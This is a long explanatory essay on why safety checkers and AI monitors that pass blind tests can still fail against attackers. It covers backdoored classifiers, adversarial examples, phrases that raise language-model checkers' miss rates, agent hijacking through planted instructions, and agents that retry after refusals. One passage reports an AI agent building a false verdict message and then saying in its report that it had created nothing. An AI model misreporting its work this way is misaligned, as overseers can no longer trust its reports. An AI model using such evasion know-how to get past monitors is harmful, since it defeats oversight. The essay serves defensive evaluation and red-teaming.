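Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests for testing language models. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such requests, the chance that all 520 answers are harmless is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. Kaur calculates this correctly and calls it the probability of false certification. At a rate of 1 in 100, it falls to 0.5%. This differs from the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which also depends on how many models are unsafe to begin with.

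To measure the strength of the evidence, she compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is p, and that it is half of p. She chose a half because safety reports often claim improvements of about that size. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one. For a clean run it is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵²⁰

At p = 0.1%, this ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should afterwards give the worse one a probability of 44%, which is a very small change for 520 prompts.

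The table applies her formulas to several rates and adds the ratio for a run with exactly one harmful answer. Ratios below 1 favour the better hypothesis.

| Harm rate under the worse hypothesis | Ratio for a clean run | Ratio for one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean run is strong evidence when the failures would be common. If the worse hypothesis is a 1% failure rate, it predicts about five harmful answers in 520, so getting none would be surprising. Even a single harmful answer favours the better hypothesis, which predicts between two and three. In the bottom row, both hypotheses predict a clean run, so getting one hardly distinguishes them, but one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the worse hypothesis. With 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than one harmful answer when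 the rate under the worse hypothesis is above about 1 in 750.

These ratios concern how often the model fails, and Kaur warns against comparing them with the much larger ratio for whether it can fail at all.

How small the ratio needs to be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want a ratio of 1/100 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the worse hypothesis is a rate of 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. She treats 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum. A clean run of that size can't halve the odds of the worse hypothesis if that hypothesis is a rate below about 1 in 72,000. She claims that a larger benchmark would be the wrong remedy for a harm that rare, but doesn't claim that any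 particular catastrophic harm is.

The ratio depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared. For the payment checker's 300 lists, it is 0.22 between miss rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 0.05 between a miss rate of 1% and no misses at all. The finance director may care more about the second comparison, since a program that only has to add up payments could plausibly have no faults. Nobody expects a miss rate of exactly zero from a language model, so Kaur's comparison is more realistic there.

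Showing that one version of a checker is better than another takes many more cases than bounding the miss rate of either. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts for each version. If the old and new payment checkers both refuse all 300 lists, the company can bound each checker's miss rate but can't tell which checker is better.

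### Very rare failures

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini. But by the rule of three, showing through testing that an aircraft meets the requirement would take three billion hours without such a failure.

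Butler and Finelli work out a similar case, in which the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. The average time to a failure is then about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

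t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Likewise, after 300 clean payment lists, someone who knew nothing beforehand should give about even odds that the next 300 from the same source would also be clean.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that the system will run for a million. The observer can conclude this only if they more or less believed it before testing. A good track record helps less than one might hope. If a team's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the eleventh will is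 11/12, which is far below the near-certainty that such a requirement demands.

Systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for one failure in a billion ten-hour periods would take about 1.3 years. They consider this of little use for aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second. They add that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

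The payment checker fits the exception. It judges one list a day, and a second program can quickly check its verdicts by adding up the payments. At a tenth of a second per list, the company could run three million forbidden lists in three and a half days, and a clean run would give a bound of one in a million. A program would have to generate the lists, because no team of writers could produce that many, and the bound would apply only to lists generated that way. If the program never generated a list of more than 50 payments, a checker that reads only the first 50 could correctly reject all three million.

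## Why a checker can pass a blind test and fail every attack

The payment checker applies the £1,000 limit incorrectly. It totals payments by payee name, exactly as typed, but the bank ignores the name and pays the account number. Suppose a list sends £700 to "Harlow Ltd" and £700 to "Harlow Limited", with the same unapproved account number for both. The checker computes two totals of £700 and approves the list, and the account receives £1,400.

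The people who wrote the 300 forbidden lists had little reason to think of putting one account under two names. When they split a payment into three, they typed the same name three times. If 1 in 1,000 of the cases they write has one account under two names, the chance that 300 cases contain none is 74%. The engineer who planted faults in copies of the checker came close to finding the flaw. One of the faulty copies that the test set failed to catch split an account's total between two spellings of its number.

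An employee who has read the code can write such a list on the first attempt and every time after. Each name can receive up to £1,000, so the employee can move £50,000 in a day with fifty names.

### One miss is enough

Let M be the miss set and D the population of forbidden lists that the writers draw from. The blind test estimates the weight of M under D:

D(M) = P(x ∈ M), where x is a list drawn from D

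For the payment checker, D(M) is 0.1%, so the bound of 0.99% was correct. But a thief doesn't draw his lists from D. He only needs to find one member of M. He can then submit only lists of that form, and the checker's miss rate on his lists is 100%.

Even if D(M) is zero, M may contain a list that a particular attacker can find, because M may include lists that the writers would never write.

A checker that does badly on a blind test is also easy to attack, because an attacker can write forbidden lists the way the test's writers do and submit them until one passes, which takes 1/D(M) tries on average. A good result doesn't rule out faster attacks. A bound of 0.99% on D(M) implies only that this crude method would take more than about 100 tries on average.

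The damage a flaw can do depends on its weight, how hard it is to find, and how often a thief can use it. A thief who has the code can find it in minutes. An employee who sees only verdicts gets one a day, so the crude method would take about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and every refusal would give someone a reason to look into that employee. But an employee who happened to try different names might succeed within a week.

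Once someone has found the flaw, they can keep using it until somebody compares the bank statements with the rule. If the supplier has sold the same checker to other companies, the flaw can be used there too. A long search can therefore be worthwhile, and only one person has to do it. By contrast, a flaw that affected only lists dated 29 February would give a thief one chance every four years, however easy it was to find.

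### What the code reveals

Unlike the specification, the code shows the method the checker uses to identify forbidden lists. Most checkers measure a stand-in for the thing the rule is about, because their builders couldn't measure the thing itself or didn't bother to. The payment checker uses the typed name as a stand-in for the account. Wherever the stand-in doesn't match the real thing, a checker can allow a forbidden list or refuse a permitted one. If two people called J. Smith have separate unapproved accounts and each is owed £600, the checker adds the payments together and refuses a permitted list. A few permitted lists of this kind in the blind test would have exposed the flaw.

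The code also shows which parts of the input the checker never reads. If it stops after the fiftieth payment, an attacker who knows this can put a forbidden payment after that point. The code also shows what the checker does when an amount is blank, a currency is unfamiliar or a calculation takes too long, which specifications often leave out. If the checker treats unreadable amounts as zero, a payment of any size will pass when its amount is written in a form that the bank's software can read but the checker can't.

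An attacker may benefit most from knowing where the checker reads an item differently from the system that acts on it. Ray defines an attacker who leaves the action unchanged and alters only what the checker sees, up to a fixed limit. He tested this by adding one fixed 16-token phrase to the text of 35 forbidden items. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of the 11 language-model checkers he tried. He had chosen the phrase in advance, so the attack didn't require access to the checkers' code or verdicts.

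Ray also works out what such an attacker does to a guarantee obtained from ordinary cases. Suppose testers have set a checker's threshold so that the chance of a miss in a run of H actions is at most δ. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η on each action, the guarantee weakens to

δ + H × η

With η at 20 percentage points and five actions, this is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

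### Rare errors can be close to everything

Many checkers are neural networks, and nobody can find their flaws just by reading their millions of weights. But an attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to an item would push the network's score furthest towards approval, make that change and repeat. This works only if the checker would wrongly approve something close to the item the attacker wants to get through.

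In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied how close inputs are to the nearest error when errors are extremely rare. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, representing a point in 500-dimensional space. Every point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to decide which sphere the point is on. The correct answer is never in doubt, because it depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

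"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new random points, so by the rule of three its error rate on such points is below 1.5 in ten million, with 95% confidence. The researchers then used the network's weights to search for errors from random starting points, staying on the same sphere so that the correct answer never changed. The search found errors, and on the inner sphere they were on average only 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

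Gilmer and colleagues prove that, on this dataset, any model with some errors must have them close to most points. If the model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least half but less than 1, and there are n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10.

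In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. If errors fill a single round patch centered on the pole and covering 1% of the surface, the patch must reach nearly to the equator, so it is close to almost every other point. A round patch keeps errors furthest away, so errors arranged in any other shape would be even closer on average. This seems wrong because ordinary spheres behave differently. On a globe of radius 1, a random point would be about 1.2 away from a round patch of the same 1% share, on average.

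Making a model more accurate increases the distance only slowly. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works, but it covers only points spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, with distance measured in a straight line. It also doesn't show how to find the errors. The search by Gilmer and colleagues found none in fewer than 100 dimensions, though this doesn't prove there weren't any. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a similar result, that in high dimensions almost every point on a sphere is a short step from any set that isn't too small.

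In real data, errors may not have to be so close to typical inputs. For MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from a typical image on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of those images therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as the network's were, and better training could push them further away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image recognition is impossible. The theorem doesn't apply to the payment checker, because changing one digit of an account number is a small step that sends the money to someone else.

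A simpler network in the same paper shows most clearly how testing a network differs from inspecting its weights. Its decisions depend on 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors if and only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 were outside that range. Gilmer and colleagues still estimate the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, because the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out on a typical input. A blind test would need about 3 × 10²⁰ cases for a 95% chance of including an error. Someone with the weights can find an error by looking through the 500 coefficients for one outside the range, then choosing an input for which the decision depends on that coefficient alone.

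They also calculate that a model could ignore 62% of a 2,000-number input and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. A random input's length is spread over all its numbers, so the 38% that the model reads are nearly always enough to classify it correctly. An attacker who knows which numbers the model ignores can put all the length in those numbers.

The flaws described so far are accidental, but a dishonest supplier can also plant one deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the supplier can put a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test can detect it by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. In their example, a bank buys a classifier that decides on loans and checks its accuracy on past applications. The supplier, who holds a secret key,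 can sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as changing the amount requested by a few pence.

### Random numbers that pass the tests

Programmers have long had the same problem with random numbers. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that uses a fixed rule to produce numbers meant to look random. One of the most widely used, the Mersenne Twister, is the default in the programming languages Python and R. Its inventors and two co-authors report that it passes stringent statistical tests on more than a billion samples (Matsumoto, Saito and colleagues, 2006, *Pseudorandom Number Generation*).

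The Mersenne Twister's internal memory holds 19,937 bits, and each output is a 32-bit number. Each output bit is 0 if the sum of certain memory bits is even and 1 if it is odd. Each output therefore gives 32 equations, and 624 outputs give 19,968, which is enough to solve for the whole memory and predict every later number. *Cryptographic Mersenne Twister and Fubuki Stream/Block Cipher* confirms that linear algebra recovers the memory from 19,937 bits of output. On his *Mersenne Twister Home Page*, Matsumoto warns that the generator is for simulations and is not cryptographically secure "as is".

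The Mersenne Twister, a random number generator, passes most statistical tests because they compare frequencies and patterns with what chance would produce, and its outputs match. A statistician can therefore examine a billion outputs and find nothing wrong, while someone who knows the generator's rule can predict the rest after seeing 624. The well-known tests it fails look for linear structure, the property that makes it predictable.

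Cryptographers use a stricter definition. As Matsumoto and colleagues explain it, a generator is secure if no efficient algorithm can guess its next output. Such a generator also passes every efficient statistical test, because any test that could tell its output from true randomness could be used to guess the next output. But a generator can pass a particular collection of tests and still be predictable to an efficient attacker. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist without assuming that some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard.

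The best-known collection of statistical tests for random number generators is SP 800-22, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains 15 tests, typically run on a million bits. In the abstract, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) warn that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", which means trying to break a system by studying how it works. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, complains that the word cryptanalysis appears three times in that abstract but never in the body, and that people still present the tests as their only evidence that a generator is fit for cryptography.

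The document describes several generators of its own, and Saarinen points out that many of them pass the tests although they are insecure. One squares its previous output, divides by a fixed number and outputs the remainder, so anyone who sees one output can compute the next. Good encryption algorithms also pass, even if their starting value is not secret and anyone could reproduce the output. The tests measure only the numbers, which are the same whether or not an attacker knows the starting value. Saarinen wants NIST to withdraw the document, but in April 2022 NIST decided to revise it instead.

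Saarinen also applies Kerckhoffs's principle to generators. Under this principle, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its key. This assumption can be too pessimistic for a safety checker, because a thief may never see the code. But the payment checker has no key, so it is safe only as long as nobody who has read its code wants to steal. The company also can't change the code as quickly as it could change a password.

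### Misses without an attacker

A checker can also fail through repetition, without anyone trying to defeat it. If it misses 1% of forbidden items and someone submits 100 independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Ray derives the general formula 1 − (1 − β)^H for the chance that a checker with a miss rate of β misses at least one of H forbidden actions in a row. For the payment checker, with a β of 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% after 100 variants and 63% after 1,000.

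Variants of this kind arise in ordinary work, without any knowledge of the flaw or intent to cause harm. A clerk enters two invoices from the same supplier and the checker rejects the list. She assumes she made a mistake, so she types one of the names in full and tries again. An AI agent told to get the invoices paid might do the same, much faster.

The formula overestimates the risk if the variants resemble each other. Under the beta-binomial model, with an average miss rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 between variants of one scenario, the chance of at least one miss in 100 variants is about 21%. At a correlation of 1, it is 1%. But people and agents who react to refusals choose variants deliberately rather than at random. They drop what the checker has just refused and try something different, which may raise the chance of a miss with each attempt.

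Ray shows that tests on recorded activity can't reveal how an agent will respond to a refusal. Two agents could behave identically when nothing stops them, each making one forbidden payment, but differ after a refusal. The first gives up, while the second tries other versions, up to 100 in all. If the checker misses 1% of independent variants, the first agent gets a forbidden payment through 1% of the time and the second 63% of the time. Recordings made without the checker look the same for both agents, and Ray proves that no method using only those recordings and the checker's scores on them can tell which agent the company has.

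He also looked for the effect in practice by running each of 389 tasks with and without a checker. In each task, an AI agent comes across malicious instructions in the material it works with. When the checker was a language model with 3 billion parameters, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. With a checker of 7 billion parameters, the figures were 29 and 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

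Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the checker as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, which is probably right for at least some of them. But if the agent's choices vary from run to run, two runs without any checker would also differ, and we would need to compare such runs to determine how many of the 5 and the 22 are due to blocking. The smaller checker had a good result, but in a larger set of runs it refused 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

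The company can limit the number of attempts by freezing the day's payments after a refusal until a person has looked at them. The clerk and the agent then get one try each, and the relevant figure is β itself. However, every false alarm also delays payments. The freeze doesn't stop the employee who has read the code, because his first list passes.

### Checkers that survive both tests

Suppose the company rewrites the payment checker. The new version reads the final instructions that the bank will carry out, adds up the whole list by the bank's own account numbers, and refuses anything it can't interpret. If the program does this correctly, there are no misses to find, either for writers who know only the rule or for a red team with the code, however long it searches. The program is short enough that someone could prove it correct, which would be better evidence than either test.

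Neural networks can sometimes become error-free too. When Gilmer and colleagues trained their simpler network on a practically unlimited supply of points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the allowed range, which proves that the network makes no errors on the two spheres. In another run, they started with every coefficient in range and continued training. The average score on test data improved, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. An update can therefore introduce errors into an error-free checker even as its average test score improves.

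A miss set can also be harmless because nobody can reach it. The company could leave the payment checker as it is and have the staff's payment entry form fill in the registered name for each account number. The checker would still approve a list with one account under two names, but nobody could submit such a list. This protection lasts only while every payment goes through the form, so if the company later lets suppliers upload their own files, attackers could use the flaw again even though the checker hasn't changed.

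Cryptography provides an extreme example. In one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct, the classifier treats part of each input as a possible digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the output. Every input has a close neighbour that triggers the backdoor, but without the secret key there is no efficient way to find one, even with a complete description of the classifier. Seeing examples doesn't help in making new ones. A red team that read the description might well notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. The team would then have good reason to reject the classifier without finding a miss.

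Their other main construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read all the weights, though the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer and relies on stronger assumptions. This backdoor's weakness is that the same secret change works on every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any input.

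## Checkers that passed their tests and were then attacked

The payment checker and its flaw are invented, but a real checker failed in much the same way. Scratch is a programming language in which children build games and animations by snapping blocks together. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) describes CertiBlock, which tidies up Scratch programs. An optimiser proposes a rewrite, such as deleting a picture that the program never uses. A separate checker compares the program before and after, and approves the rewrite only if it can establish that the player will see and hear the same things. The checker does its own analysis and ignores the optimiser's claims, so it is meant to reject bad rewrites even if those claims are mistaken or deliberately false.

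A forbidden case is therefore a rewrite that changes what the player sees or hears.

### Tests built from the checker's own conditions

CertiBlock handles six kinds of rewrite, and the checker has a list of conditions for each. Each kind also has its own tests, with permitted rewrites and one forbidden rewrite for every condition. The checker passed all 274 tests.

The forbidden cases came from the checker's own list of conditions, so the test wasn't blind and couldn't show that the list was missing a condition.

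An independent audit then found eight misses, and the auditors confirmed each one in the software that runs Scratch programs. Four involved deleting unused pictures and other material, two involved deleting code that supposedly never runs, and two involved deleting a visual change that the program soon overwrites. In every case, the checker had overlooked a way the rewrite could have a visible effect.

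One of the eight concerned costumes, the pictures a sprite (a character or object in a Scratch program) can wear. Scratch numbers each sprite's costumes from 1. Suppose a cat has three costumes: asleep, standing and jumping. It is wearing the second, and no block uses the first.

1. The optimiser deletes the sleeping costume.
2. The remaining costumes move up, so the standing costume changes from number 2 to number 1.
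3. The optimiser changes the cat's current costume from 2 to 1, so the cat still appears standing.
4. The checker finds that nothing used the deleted costume and that the cat looks the same, and approves the rewrite.
5. A second sprite reads the cat's costume number and displays it. The player used to see a 2 and now sees a 1.

The tests covered deleting a costume and correcting the number, but none included a second sprite that read the number. The checker had treated the cat's picture as everything the player can see, much as the payment checker treats the typed name as the account. The repaired checker looks for anything that reads costume numbers and refuses a deletion that would change those numbers.

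Eight is a count of flaws, not a miss rate, and Si and Zhang don't say how many rewrites the auditors tried.

Si and Zhang then tested the repaired checker on 4,278 altered rewrites, based on 300 randomly chosen projects and 400 student projects. They made each one by adding an undeclared second edit, such as deleting an unrelated block, to a rewrite the optimiser had proposed. The checker refused them all. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it wrongly accepts rewrites is about 0.07%, but this applies only to rewrites with an undeclared extra edit.

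All six kinds of rewrite require the two versions of the program to differ only by the declared edit, and that condition alone is enough to refuse all 4,278 cases. The costume deletion met this condition. The checker would therefore probably have refused all 4,278 before the repairs too. It is as if the company corrected how the payment checker handles names, then tested it on thousands of lists that each included a £5,000 payment to a stranger.

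A smaller experiment is more informative about the flaws that the audit found. Si and Zhang wrote a careless optimiser that deletes overwritten visual changes without checking whether the player could have seen them. On the same 700 projects it made 256 deletions, of which 51 changed what the player saw. The checker refused all 51. These forbidden cases arose in real programs and broke the conditions that matter, but with only 51 of them, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 5.7%. They also cover just one of the six kinds of rewrite, and not the kind in which the audit found four misses.

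Si and Zhang also ran the programs before and after 394 rewrites that the checker had approved. In 388 cases the player would have noticed no difference, and in the other six the program's behaviour varied too much from run to run to compare. Each run covered only the first 240 steps, so the experiment could not detect differences that appear later in a game. It measures the share of approved rewrites that are forbidden, which is not the miss rate. A poor checker could do well on it if the optimiser rarely proposed anything forbidden.

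### What a proof covers

Two of CertiBlock's eight misses were rewrites that delete an overwritten change. Si and Zhang have a machine-checked proof that such rewrites are safe under certain conditions, but it applies to a mathematical model of Scratch. The checker is a separate Python program, and it failed to recognise some blocks that break those conditions.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes checkers that come with proofs about their own code. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents build them to check the answers of solvers, programs that look for solutions to logical problems. Anyone can check a solution that a solver finds, but there is nothing to inspect when it reports that none exists, for example that an attacker has no route into a network. The solver therefore supplies a certificate, a step-by-step proof of its answer, and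 the checker approves the answer only if the steps that answer depends on are valid. The agents also wrote machine-checked proofs that the checkers never approve a certificate for a problem that does have a solution.

Ordinary software tools were meant to stop the agents from tampering with specifications, proofs and tests. The AI agent that coordinated the others wrote a list of attacks on both the checkers and these tools to find out which ones would succeed.

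| Planted attack | What should stop it | Number planted | Passed before repairs | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | Formally verified checker | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Faulty translation of a program into a logical problem | Formally verified validator | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change to a protected specification | Ordinary tool | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden way around a proof | Ordinary tool | 4 | 2 | 0 |
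| Test that cannot fail | Ordinary tool, added as a repair | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict message | Ordinary tool | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified components stopped all 44 attacks aimed at them, while 14 of the other 17 passed.

Five false certificates are too few for us to learn much from. Taken as a random sample, they would give a bound of 45%. Most of the confidence comes from the proofs, and Philipp has other evidence that the proofs made a difference. Two verified checkers of the same type rejected about 3,200 faulty certificates in a larger test, whereas three existing checkers without such proofs approved certificates for false answers.

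The false verdict messages came from code that the checker's proof didn't cover, so the proof still held. The verified part of the checker correctly rejected a certificate, but the few lines of unverified code that print the result printed a message that it had passed. A payment checker could fail in the same way if it rejected a list but the software that reports its verdict sent the bank an approval. Philipp's first repair stopped the original attack, but an outside reviewer then devised two variants that got past it. A second repair stopped all three attacks.

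This is a good reason to be cautious about the zeros in the last column, which, as Philipp points out, come from rerunning the attacks that the repairs were designed to stop. The catalogue also contains only attacks that somebody thought of. Philipp had wanted AI agents to invent attacks on their own, but the models' safety guardrails prevented or halted the work. Before the guardrails intervened, one agent had produced the first false verdict message but said in its report that it had created nothing.

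The verified validator had a worse record during development. It relies on a formal description of what the programs mean, and that description failed four of its six reviews, although the validator had reported complete success in every round. In the fourth review, a reviewer constructed a false claim, and the system validated and certified it because two of its components read the same text differently. The proofs assumed that these components read their input correctly.

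The proofs also say nothing about false alarms. A checker that secretly refused certain valid certificates would still satisfy them.

### An attacker who knows everything

Some checkers withstand even attackers who have full knowledge of them. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an AI model plans when to charge a battery or which power stations to run. The model proposes several actions at once. The checker simulates them in order and stops at the first one that would break a hard limit, such as the battery's capacity. If it can't use even the first action, a slower, trusted solver supplies a safe one.

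Zhou and colleagues replaced the model with an attacker that tried to break the limits. The attacker had full knowledge of the checker, the simulation and the solver, and it replanned at every step. It broke a limit in all 100 battery episodes and all 50 power-scheduling episodes without the checker, and in none with it. The upper bounds on the attacker's success rate with the checker are 2.95% of battery episodes and 5.8% of power-scheduling episodes, which are too high to reassure anyone who runs a power grid.

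The checker's design is a better reason for confidence than the number of episodes. The rule concerns the state an action leads to, and the checker calculates that state instead of relying on a proxy. An attacker who controls only the proposals can't get a forbidden action through unless the simulation is wrong or the code has a bug. Refusing a proposal is also safe, because the solver can always supply another action.

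A second component of the system learns to estimate a plan's cost. Because its estimates can be wrong, Zhou and colleagues did not use it to decide whether an action was safe. If they had, and its estimates could be off by up to ε, an attacker could look for an action that exceeds the limit by less than ε, and the component might approve it.

The attacker did make the checker refuse everything, so the slow solver had to choose every action and the AI model saved no time. In a different test, an attacker that aimed to raise costs in power scheduling pushed them over the nominal budget without breaking a hard limit. Someone who wants to cause expense or delay may therefore still have reason to attack this system.

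The result also depends on how well the simulation matches the real equipment. Zhou and colleagues added random errors of up to 20% of the state's range to the checker's predictions and still saw no violations in 100 episodes. But someone who could tamper with a battery's sensors would choose the errors deliberately.

### Known attacks and new ones

A language model that reads emails on someone's behalf has no exact rule for distinguishing its user's instructions from those a stranger has planted. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions into something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, and the agent follows them instead of doing only what its user asked. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025, compares how well an agent resists known attacks and new ones.

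The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. No separate checker sat between the agent and its tools, so the results measure the model's own resistance to attack. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the results are not direct evidence about current models.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task and an attacker tries to make the agent do something else. The model was among the most resistant that AgentDojo's developers had tested, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

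CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They worked on a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace and measured success on tasks they had set aside. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the increase can't come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

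The 11% figure was therefore correct for known attacks. The model resisted those much better than its predecessor, but the improvement didn't extend to attacks designed for the new model.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have risen to almost 100%. The success rates must therefore have differed a lot between tasks. For example, the average would be 80% if the attacks always succeeded within 25 attempts on four tasks and never succeeded on the fifth.

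The average also combines very different kinds of harm. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. CAISI found that attacks often succeeded at running the malicious program, which matters far more to the user than whether the average is 57% or 80%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025, later published at USENIX Security 2026) reported attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences for language models. The attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of these, although most of the papers introducing the defences had reported rates near zero.

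The same thing had already happened in image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and defeated them all, both with full knowledge of the detector and with black-box access. At that time almost nobody tested a defence against attacks designed for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly everyone did by 2020. The team still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, and cut the accuracy of one from 50% to 0.16%. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. Designers' failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. This applies to Zhou and colleagues, who wrote the attacker that their checker defeated,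 so the argument from the checker's design matters more than the 150 episodes.

### Comparing the cases

| What the attackers faced | Earlier evidence in its favour | What the attackers knew | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiBlock's checker for Scratch rewrites | 274 tests, all passed | The ways in which a player can notice a change | 8 misses |
| Formally verified checkers and validator | Proofs and extensive testing | The system's code and some earlier attacks | No misses in 44 attacks |
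| Ordinary tools around the verified checkers | The agents' own checks | The system's code | 14 of 17 attacks passed |
| Checker for battery and power-station plans | A proof that it never applies an unsafe action, under stated assumptions | Everything | No violations in 150 episodes |
| Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% success for the strongest known attack | How this model responded to attacks | 81% success for the strongest new attack |
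| Ten detectors of altered images (2017) | Mostly tests with attacks not designed for the detector | Everything in one setting, black-box access in another | All ten defeated |
| Thirteen image-classifier defences (2020) | Usually the designers' own adaptive attacks | Everything | All thirteen circumvented |

The checkers that withstood attack directly calculate what their rule is about, such as whether a certificate's steps are valid or a battery's charge is within its limits. CertiBlock's rule sounds just as precise, but it depends on whether a player might notice a change. That can happen in many ways, and handling them took almost 10,000 lines of code.

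This comparison rests on a handful of cases that are not a random sample. A successful attack on a well-known defence is easier to publish than a failed one. Suppose attackers examine 100 checkers that have passed their tests and break 20 of them. If half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures are published, readers will see ten broken checkers and four that held. They might conclude that attackers can break 71% of such checkers, when the true figure is 20%.

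Selection can also work the other way, by keeping successful attacks from being published. A company that finds a serious flaw in its checker has good reasons to keep quiet about it, at least until it has fixed the flaw. Si and Zhang could write openly about their eight misses because they had already fixed them. People who propose a new design, as Zhou and colleagues do, would probably rather publish a failed attack than a successful one.

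Tramèr and colleagues partly addressed this problem by choosing their thirteen defences first and reporting every result. If the thirteen were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that attackers this skilled would break at least 79% of such defences. But they chose papers that leading conferences had accepted and that illustrated different ideas, so the 79% is only a rough guide even for image classifiers, and it doesn't apply to programs that add up payments.

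One confirmed case is enough to show that a checker can pass its tests and still have misses, so selection matters much less for this narrower claim. A company that attacks several of its own checkers could learn how often they fail if it lists them all beforehand and records every result, including searches that find nothing.

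## Running a red team and reading its result

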